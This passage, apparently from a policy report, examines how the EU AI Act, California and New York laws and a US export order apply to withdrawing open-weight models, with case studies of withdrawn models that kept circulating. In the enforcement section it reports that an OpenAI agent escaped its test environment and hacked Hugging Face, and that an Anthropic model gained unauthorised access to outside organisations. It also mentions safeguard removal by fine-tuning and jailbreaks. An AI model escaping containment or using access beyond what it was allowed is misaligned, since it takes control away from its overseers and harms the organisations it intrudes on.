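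Fine-tuning a model to disable its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, yet it may change the model's systemic risk more than a large training run would. Someone who does this might count as a provider under the general principle despite falling far below the indicator. In its published answers, the European Commission treats the one-third figure more like a rule, and says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. This helps developers of minority-language and medical versions, but it also means that many copies with their safeguards removed have no provider of their own.

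The rules are harder to apply to merged models. When the European Commission estimates a merged model's total compute, it includes the compute that went into each component model. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would together pass the systemic-risk threshold, even though merging them might take only an afternoon on an ordinary computer. It is unclear whether the one-third test would make the person who merged them a provider.

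A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards, before publishing, while it can still decide not to publish.

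### Security duties that end with publication

Commitment 6, which covers protection against theft and unauthorised access, has the Code's clearest statement of when a duty ends. Signatories must protect a model until someone publishes its weights for download or the signatory securely deletes them. Once the weights are public, they no longer need protection from theft. The wording does not specify who must publish the weights, so a leak might also end the duty.

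The same commitment, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, exempts a model from the security measures if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. One company's release can therefore end another company's duty. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, any closed model with weaker capabilities would have become exempt. The reason for the exemption is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking, so a developer in that position would be wise to keep its security in place.

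The exemption also works against any scheme that depends on being able to withdraw models. Each strong open release removes the Code's reason for guarding weaker closed models, and if those models are stolen, the copies are as hard to recall as published ones.

### Monitoring, reassessment and the Code's own kind of expiry

Other duties in the Code continue after publication. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models on the market, and several of its suggested methods suit open weights: collecting feedback, paying people who report faults, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer can do all of this without access to anyone's machine, but it will learn mainly what people choose to make public.

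Before placing a model on the market, a signatory to the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". This is close to a validity period that ends with an event instead of on a set date. The justification can lapse on the day somebody discovers a new attack, whereas a certificate would still run for its full four years.

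Measure 7.6 sets out what must happen then. Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The listed examples are:

- one of the conditions foreseen in the report has come about;
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computing power;
- people are using it, or building it into systems, in materially different ways;
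- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better testing methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Signatories have a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update after becoming aware of the problem. If the cause is a deliberate change they plan to release, they must finish before releasing it. They must carry out a full new risk assessment, log the changes, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

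A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. A developer could argue that a published file never changes and so needs no six-monthly update. Once the developer has released better models, the requirement stops applying to the old one. The duty to respond to new evidence remains, and for open weights it is probably more useful than the six-monthly update.

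A model that has been through the process can serve as a "safe reference model", which allows signatories to do less work on similar newer models. Models that were on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify, if the signatory knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. This deadline has some force because it applies to a company that is still selling a newer model.

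Suppose a signatory publishes a model in January 2027. Its report justifies the release on the grounds that the model refuses to help with biological weapons and that a skilled team would need several weeks to remove the refusals. In June, somebody posts a program that removes them in an afternoon. The developer's monitoring should find the program. Because this meets a condition stated in the report, the developer must assess the risks again.

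If the developer concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The developer can take down the download page and publish a more robust version, but anyone with a January copy and the June program still has a model that will help. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must send follow-up reports at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures. It is unclear what would count as resolving an incident caused by a copy the developer cannot reach.

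The Code was evidently written with such cases in mind. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability and for people getting round the safeguards, and Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the way the developer distributes the model. One suggestion is to hold back the weights at first. The developer must do all of this before publication, but doesn't need the AI Office's approval. A signatory that has the office's trust and submits an interim report may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release. That delay is tolerable for a closed model, but an open-weight model could spread around the world before an official reads the report.

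### What a recall order could require

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), and request measures such as mitigating risks or recalling a model from the market (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines recall for AI systems by what the measure aims to do, not whether it succeeds, and has no separate definition for models. If the same approach applies to models, an open-weight provider could be required to take down its own download pages, stop offering the model through paid services, ask other sites to remove their copies, warn the companies it knows to be using the model, and publish a corrected version. It might also have to change its licence, although new terms would bind only later users unless the old licence was revocable.

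The provider cannot delete other people's copies. Article 93, as the Commission summarises it, concerns measures by providers, so an order would not directly bind the people who hold those copies. A provider might also be able to comply with an order by blocking downloads only in the EU, and European users could then get a copy from abroad.

A sensible order would list actions that the provider can carry out. The provider could not comply with an order to end all use of the model, and a fine for failing to do so would be hard to defend in court. A fine could still be fair for breaches that the provider could have avoided, such as publishing the model without an adequate risk assessment.

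### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Detailed rules on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules also cover the technical means providers must use to give the Commission access to a model. Access is hardly a problem for open-weight models, because officials can download the weights themselves.

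Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects.

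On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was giving a warning, not an order, in response to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation followed incidents described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

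Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer that has published a model's weights commercially can't claim that exemption for that model. The investigation otherwise has little bearing on open weights, because it concerns companies that can change or switch off the models on their own machines.

### Providers abroad and providers that no longer exist

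The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission, uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU can count as placing it on the market, and the developer is the provider even if another company runs the site. Moonshot therefore has, in principle, the same duties for a model it offers to European users as a company in Paris would.

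These duties can be hard to enforce against foreign providers. A foreign provider must appoint a representative, which gives the AI Office somebody in Europe to deal with. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, lists the appointment among what the office now expects. But providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. If a foreign developer has no office, customers or assets in the EU, a fine may be impossible to collect, and the Commission's influence then depends on how much the developer wants to do business in Europe later.

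A developer can also avoid the Act's obligations by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in Europe, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The Commission can reach that company more easily, though the company may know little about the model's training. The rule is for models first supplied outside the EU, and it is doubtful that a developer could use it to end its duties for a model already on the European market.

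Neither the guidelines nor the Code's safety chapter contains a rule for a provider that has dissolved. If a start-up published a systemic-risk model in 2027 and went bankrupt in 2029, the duties would continue on the broad reading of the lifecycle because people would still be using the model, but nobody would be left to perform them. A company that bought the start-up's assets and published its own new models would be the provider of those models. It would less clearly be the provider of the old model, which the start-up had placed on the market. Someone who modifies the old model becomes a provider only if the modification passes the one-third threshold, and then only of the modified model.

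The AI Office could still download the orphaned model, test it and warn users, but it would lack the start-up's records unless somebody had kept them. The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least ten years after placing a model on the market, but this is hard to enforce once the signatory has gone. Depositing the documents with the AI Office at release would solve this with little effort, and for systemic-risk models the Model Report already provides some of the information.

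### Duties without control

Developers of open models can reasonably complain that the law may require them to mitigate risks for as long as anyone uses a model, even though they gave up the means of doing so when they published it. Each release adds another set of duties, so a small laboratory with ten old models could spend much of its time on files it no longer cares about. Some developers might respond by keeping their weights private, excluding Europe or putting each model in a company that they can later close.

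The complaint is strongest against duties to control the copies and much weaker against duties to provide information. A hospital running a four-year-old model needs to know if someone has found a way to make it leak patient records, and the developer is often the first to hear. Posting a warning on the download page takes little effort, and the hospital can act on it even though the developer can't change the hospital's copy. Documentation helps the hospital run its own tests, and incident reports may help the AI Office see that several apparently unrelated accidents have the same cause.

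Continuing duties also affect the decision to publish. A developer that expects to spend years monitoring a model and answering questions about it has a reason to find its faults early. The effect is probably modest for a rich company but could be severe for a university group, which is one argument for the current rules, which reserve the heaviest duties for the most capable models.

The Commission could make the burden more predictable by setting a minimum period for warnings and documentation after the developer stops distributing the model. The guidelines already allow for proportionate measures, so developers could do less as use declines. One team at the AI Office could also watch public forums for new attacks on hundreds of old models, so that each developer would not have to do this separately.

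## Models withdrawn by their developers that kept circulating

Some developers have taken down a model's download page without a recall order. Microsoft deleted a language model in 2024 and an image generator in 2026, and the company Runway deleted an older image generator in 2024. Google took a narrower step in 2025 and removed its Gemma models from one of its own services. Copies of all these models remained easy to find, whether the model had been public for a few hours or almost two years.

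### WizardLM-2: a few hours in public

On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The team put the weights of the largest and smallest on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, and promised to release the third within days.

The weights of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 disappeared within hours of release. When a user asked why, the team, posting as WizardLM, apologised. It said it had not released a model for months and had accidentally skipped a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). It promised to run the test quickly and publish the models again. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, after testing whether it can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent content.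 This approval is a company's internal equivalent of a certificate, and WizardLM-2 never had it. Microsoft ended the supply at once, as a regulator would want a manufacturer to do.

Several people had already downloaded Microsoft's WizardLM 2 models and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* and Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had deployed the largest one almost as soon as it appeared. It kept the model available after Microsoft withdrew it and ran its own toxicity test. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft had started from, so a customer searching for Microsoft's name might have missed it. On 23 May, more than five weeks after the withdrawal,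 somebody published a version of the smallest model modified to refuse fewer requests. The hosting company Featherless has offered that version.

Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. None of these outlets reported that Microsoft asked anyone to remove a copy, and the irrevocable Apache licence would have given it little basis for doing so. A later post by the WizardLM team promoted a paper about its training methods but did not announce a re-release. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted the model had to use a copy that Microsoft had not tested.

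### Stable Diffusion 1.5: almost two years in public

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from text. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), and published it on Hugging Face in 2022. A saved copy of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page shows files almost two years old and 11,200 likes.

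In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train image generators. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel, the Stanford researcher behind the work, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where people often used it for abusive images and it had no safeguards to block them.

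Runway removed version 1.5 eight months later, in late August 2024. It called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it was no longer actively maintaining, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing made people wonder whether the abuse findings were the real reason, but Runway's explanation did not mention them.

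Other users soon re-uploaded the model to Hugging Face. In *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, flishh labels the upload a mirror of Runway's deprecated page and disclaims any connection with the company. ZXC172 calls another copy an "archival re-upload" in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and warns that the model is several major generations out of date.

Re-uploaded copies of a withdrawn model were among the most downloaded new entries on Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the site's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. One of their rankings covers only models that first appeared in the final year of that period. DeepSeek-R1, probably the most talked-about open model of 2025, came first with 2.8% of the downloads. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4% and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came fifth with 1.1%, so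 together they drew more downloads than DeepSeek-R1. Runway's own page dated from 2022, so both entries must be re-uploads made around or after the time of the removal.

Some of that traffic probably came from software that downloads the model automatically, after its maintainers replaced Runway's address with a mirror's. But that change is easy to make, and if Runway wanted people to stop using the model, the removal largely failed.

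### Gemma: withdrawn from one service

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight models whose third generation came out in March 2025. That autumn, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that when asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma invented an allegation and linked to news articles that did not exist. VentureBeat reported that on 31 October Google announced it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, "to prevent confusion". According to Fortune (2025), Google said Gemma was for developers and researchers and not meant for factual questions.

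Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, where non-specialists were most likely to use it, but made no attempt to get copies back. Developers could still send requests to Gemma on Google's servers and download the weights, as Ars Technica's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* pointed out.

In a second letter, published as *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn objected that closing AI Studio did nothing about the hundreds of applications into which developers had already built the same weights. She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that to Gemini, its closed model, but by then it could not do it to Gemma. She referred to more than 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma, although such figures count file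 requests, not people.

The removal does not seem to have discouraged developers much. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Gemma accounted for roughly 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face from May 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes months before and after the complaint.

### Mage-Flow: about a week in public

ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported on 22 July 2026 that Microsoft had released a compact image generator under the MIT licence, which permits copying. According to M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg saved a copy from Microsoft's Hugging Face page around 30 July and uploaded it to the same site after Microsoft removed the page. M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal.

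M-vdBerg, who runs this mirror carefully, states that the weights are identical to Microsoft's, keeps the original documentation, lists checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), and repeats Microsoft's condition that people use the model only for research. But the line for Microsoft's exact version number is still a blank template, so users cannot tell from the page which version this is. M-vdBerg has not reviewed the model's safety and cannot answer questions about how it behaves. Copies of the model still circulate, but they no longer receive the maintenance that only Microsoft could provide.

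M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks, and the page is still up, which suggests that Microsoft has not asked. Deleting the mirror would not stop the model from circulating, because Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page also offers its files, including a compressed version, repackaged for ComfyUI, a popular program for making images. That page lists Microsoft's deleted page as the source.

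### How far derivatives spread

Mirrors are the easiest to find because they usually keep the model's name. Derivatives are harder to find and far more numerous. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can record which model they started from, and the study used these entries to draw family trees.

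One of the trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. If IBM deleted its original page, most of the family would still descend from models that other people control. Some families are much larger. The ten largest grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

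Laufer and colleagues also compared models with their descendants and found that the descendants tend to have more permissive licences, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. The descendants' documentation tends to be shorter and more often follows a template, and about a third of all models on the site have no documentation. A developer who planned to withdraw a model and wrote an end date into its licence, or a warning into its documentation, could not count on either reaching a user three generations later.

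A flaw in a withdrawn model may well spread further than the warning about it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) describes earlier research that found critical vulnerabilities in open-source AI projects and showed that they can spread to other projects that build on the affected ones. That research does not show how often models pass on a particular flaw. Fine-tuning may also remove a flaw by accident, so each derivative needs its own test.

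These family trees are incomplete because they depend on what uploaders choose to record, although researchers are developing technical ways to recognise related models that uploaders haven't declared. Lambert and Brand's count omits even more. It includes a derivative only if the derivative names one of the models they track and has more than five downloads, and it excludes copies that were only repackaged to run on personal computers.

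Such repackaging now happens on a large scale. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations specialising in it supplied over 22% of downloads for models from the year to August 2025. Many users therefore get their weights from an intermediary and may never see the developer's page. A developer who wants to withdraw a model also has to persuade the intermediaries to remove their copies, but the big ones are few and easy to identify.

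Hosting sites can remove a model even if its developer does not. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had disabled its safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, including others by the same creator, and in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face forbids models designed for breaking into systems, but people may remove safeguards for other reasons. The company did not explain why it had singled out this model.

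Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from distributing the result to everyone. Takedowns by hosts therefore still help, but a host must decide separately on each derivative, whoever made the original.

### How use of old models declines

Most models fall out of use without anybody withdrawing them. Meta's Llama is the clearest case. Lambert and Brand examined data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on many companies' servers. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4% of the text that open models processed there. By August their recorded share was zero, because the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month and Llama had dropped out of the top ten. Users had moved to newer models, mostly Chinese ones.

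Hosting companies respond to changes in demand. DeepInfra tells customers on its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page that it has replaced the model with a newer one "due to low usage" and redirects their requests. It did not need a safety finding or legal deadline to do this. If a model is too large for most people to run themselves, losing its commercial hosts comes close to retiring it.

Small models depend much less on hosts. Many models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) run on an ordinary gaming computer, and models of this size make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. They also found that Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face after it had disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten, so developers were still starting projects on Llama after paying users had mostly abandoned it.

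Downloads of a typical model seem to slow with age. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that cumulative downloads of several DeepSeek models flattened over time, which it attributes to the arrival of better models. The evidence is fairly thin because the download data began only in September 2024 and the same mathematical curve fitted many other models poorly.

The speed of the decline also varies widely between models. Lambert and Brand compare a model's total downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 had about four times as many downloads as that benchmark model after a week, but less than 0.8 times as many after three months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many after a week and 20 times as many after six months. A regulator who set one validity period for all models, assuming they decline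 at similar rates, would badly misjudge one of these two.

Use is also heavily concentrated. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models recurred, so the lists contained only 2,875 different ones, but these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads over five years. The site held 1.88 million models at the end of that period. Somebody who monitored a few thousand models and their main copies would therefore cover about half of the downloads, so the task looks much more feasible than the total suggests. The other half is spread over a vast number of models that few people examine.

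### What download counts miss

Lambert and Brand note that download counts overstate how many people use a model, especially a small one, because automated tests and bots request the same files repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by counting at most one download per user per day and ignoring models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

They still found an implausible amount of traffic for models from before 2023, which they attribute to outdated software that keeps loading models nobody really uses. For example, a popular program for running language models fetched a small Meta model every time its developers tested their code. Their main rankings therefore count only downloads made within a year of a model's appearance on the site. This is a sensible way to measure popularity, but it assumes that old models have few real users, so it cannot show whether they do. Stable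 Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, passed the filter only because it was re-uploaded and given a new date.

Other errors cause download counts to understate use. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and run it for thousands of customers, but this counts as one download. Hugging Face's figures exclude copies from other sites, and Hugging Face does not track downloads of M-vdBerg's Mage-Flow mirror at all. For withdrawn models, the most serious gap is that somebody who saved the weights in 2022 and has used them every day since adds nothing to the count for 2026. A falling download curve shows that fewer people are acquiring a model, but those who already have it may still be using it.

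Lifetime download totals can never fall, so they don't show how many people run a model now. In Lambert and Brand's lists from May 2026, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 leads its size class with 152.4 million downloads, and a version of Llama 2 from 2023 is ninth with 31.2 million. Both were once very popular, and their totals still include the downloads from that time.

### Who keeps an old model

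Scientists have a good reason to keep copies of withdrawn models, because they may need them to repeat earlier experiments. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% relied on at least one that the company had shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. Papers based on open weights most often used models with seven or eight billion parameters, such as early Llama and Mistral models. Anyone who has a copy of these older models can still run the same experiments, which an effective withdrawal would prevent.

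Other people keep an old model because nothing has forced them to change it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced hosted models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, when the application had already begun to fail, even though the companies had given between two weeks and a year of notice. The true record may be worse, because the method only finds applications that somebody repaired.

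Most of these developers waited even though they knew their software would break on a published date. A clinic or small firm that runs a downloaded model has no such deadline and will probably keep using it until a customer, an insurer or an inspector asks about it.

A smaller group wants the old model because of its faults. Hackers will usually prefer a newer model, but image generators are different. According to ABC News, the Stanford researchers called the Stable Diffusion version that Runway removed the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and its developers had filtered it only lightly. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A successor that makes better images is of no use to someone who wants such a tool if it refuses the request or never learned from such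 pictures.

Most people will therefore stop using an old model, and its developer can speed this up a little by withdrawing it, which removes the most convenient source. People who chose the model for something that developers deliberately left out of its successors are less likely to stop, even after a withdrawal, and each safety improvement in newer models gives them another reason to keep the old copy.

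## American shutdown orders and copies outside the developer's control

Microsoft and Runway chose to take their models down. In 2024 California's legislature tried to ensure that developers of the largest models could switch them off in an emergency. After months of argument, the bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models worldwide in a single evening. Anthropic could do this so quickly because no copies existed outside its control.

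### How SB 1047 came to define a shutdown

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon AI had helped design. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed that August, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million worth of computing power to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and to describe the conditions for doing so.

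Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, as well as the operation of "a covered model controlled by a developer" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. A university that downloaded a published model would have controlled its copy, so the developer would not have needed a way to shut it down.

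The first draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession "of a person", which meant any individual, company or other organisation. Taken literally, this required developers to be able to stop copies running on other people's computers. A developer could avoid the duty by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability. Without that certification, it could hardly have published the model's weights and still complied.

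In a May coalition letter, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. The coalition said this would impede open-sourcing. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, replied that the shutdown duty applied only while a model remained in the original developer's possession. He argued that the provision therefore favored open developers over closed ones, because publishing the weights ended the duty for the published copies. The February draft did not state this limit, though Wiener may always have intended it.

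By early June the definition covered only machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, a large group of linked machines that can train AI. It also excluded models obtained under a standard open licence, described indirectly as one that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

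The committee proposed simpler wording that excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, and explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. It assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the committee's text applied the control limit only to derivatives, and not to "a covered model" itself. The August version extended the limit to covered models.

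The committee also corrected the opposite mistake in the June draft, which exempted derivatives from most of the bill and counted unmodified copies as derivatives, whoever held them. A developer could have copied its own model onto a second set of machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee solved both problems by making the duty depend on control, so that the duty covered every copy the developer could stop and no others.

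### What the developer still had to answer for

Open-model developers kept objecting after the definition changed. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener for further improvements so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta and IBM, predicted that the burdens on open-source development would make people more dependent on proprietary systems. Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop publishing models to reduce their liability.

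They had some reason to worry, because the shutdown duty was only one part of the bill. The August text also banned the release of a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers had to test for this risk before release and explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, though they did not have to stop copies that strangers had modified.

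The committee doubted that this was possible. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model until somebody used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to alter it, nearly a third of the compute that made a model covered. (The EU's indicator for a new provider is also one third.) The committee cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training data, so a developer would have been responsible for an enormous range of possible changes below the threshold.

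Under the committee's version of SB 1047, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The August text instead required yearly audits from 2026, a yearly re-evaluation of the safeguards, and a signed statement to the state's Attorney General. Developers would have had to keep submitting the statements while the model remained in public use or available for it. A bad audit could have led to a lawsuit against the developer, but it would not have shut down the university's copy.

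The bill came closest to covering outside copies in its rules for companies that rent out computers. It required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using "to train or operate models under the customer's control", if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped a large business from running a published model on rented machines, but it would not have affected a clinic using its own server.

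### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has no shutdown requirement and has been in force since January 2026. According to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, written before SB 53 became law, the bill did not make developers liable for harm their models caused. Its drafters also meant to spare startups and researchers who fine-tune other companies' models or use open-source ones.

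SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessment of those risks for each new model. Publishing the weights counts as a release, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

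After release, SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have required incident reports about derivatives only if the developer controlled them. SB 53 covers incidents involving the developer's models without that limit, so it probably includes a disaster caused by a downloaded copy. The developer would have to report such a disaster even if it had no way to stop the copy, and SB 53 doesn't require it to have one.

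New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, also relies on disclosure. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act does not require a developer to keep control of a model it has published.

Both laws therefore require things that the developer of a published model can do, but they omit the power that Wiener first sought. If a certified model later turned out to be dangerous, California and New York would learn of it sooner, but neither law would take the model out of use.

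### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, three days before the government's order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter about Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

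Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, without first issuing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a country. This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even its own employees.

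Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late the same Friday.

Anthropic said the government gave it no specific details of its concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). An article on the legal site Lawfare reports that the letter cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. It describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

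The order's legal basis was open to doubt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". American law can treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the country. But Anthropic's customers send questions to the company's machines and get answers back without ever receiving the models, and it is far from obvious that this counts as exporting them. Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls to such access unprecedented. Anthropic complied before any court could consider the question.

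The department first authorised release to specific trusted partners, then ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). It did so after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The sequence is also consistent with the department using the shutdown to obtain the safeguards and lifting it once Anthropic agreed to them.

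In either case, the department got what a regulator would want from an expired certificate. The model went out of use, the developer improved its safeguards, and use resumed 18 days later. This was possible without an expiry date because the developer controlled every copy, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o.

### Why published weights would have escaped
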